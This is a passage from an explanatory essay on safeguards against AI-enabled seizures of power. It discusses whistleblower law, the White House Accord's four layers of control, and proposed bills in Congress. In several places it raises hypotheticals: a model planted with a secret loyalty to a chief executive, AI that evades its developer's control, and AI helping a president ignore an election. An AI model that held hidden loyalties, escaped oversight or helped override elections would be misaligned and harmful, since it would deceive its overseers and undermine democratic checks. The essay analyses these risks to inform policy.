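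No such right exists yet. The public can buy access to most leading models, but companies have kept some of their strongest ones for selected partners because of what criminals could do with them. Giving courts and legislators access would be safer than releasing the weights to everybody. Even with the same model, a defendant who could afford to run one copy for an hour would be at a disadvantage against prosecutors who could run a thousand copies for a month.

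### Protecting people who report abuses

Most of these safeguards depend on someone finding out that a leader is breaking the rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or AI that evades its developer's control. The law might not protect an engineer who reported that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive, because the model might not have hurt anyone and the developer would be fully in control of it.

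Federal employees who handle secrets usually have to report abuses to an inspector general or to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Legal protection for whistleblowers would also matter less once AI had replaced most of the employees who might witness abuses.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

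On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
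2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor and the board committee could help catch a chief executive who was planting a secret loyalty, if they thought to look for one. But not every board could stop him. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors. None of the four layers limits what the government may do with AI.

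The accord is also voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Amodei described the accord as only "a start".

Congress is considering stronger rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models'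 unintended actions cause to other people.

These bills would do more about accidents and misuse than about a leader who seized power. An AI that helped a president ignore an election would be doing what its user intended, so liability for unintended actions would not apply. Evaluators inside the companies would be valuable witnesses, but if they reported to the Commerce Department, they would ultimately answer to the president. A regulator that could block models could even help him, by approving obedient ones and delaying those of a company he disliked. The dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. Congress could reduce the risk by having some of the evaluators report to Congress, as auditors at the Government Accountability Office already do.

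Amodei anticipates part of this problem. He wants any power to block models to include protections against political favouritism and to cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the others worse. Seizure of power isn't one of the four, though he addresses it separately in his ideas about weapons, data brokers and access to AI. But the legislative proposals Anthropic published with the essay, and promised to back with substantial funding, were about testing models and helping people who lose their jobs.

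Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but still expects safeguards to help. Removing some would require other people's consent, and leaders may not consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. Forethought also argues that even powerful people have a reason to accept limits while they don't know who will end up in control. In the United States, neither party can be sure of winning the presidency in 2028, so both have a reason to agree now on limits for the winner. A leader whose AI was already good enough to guarantee the result would not have that reason.
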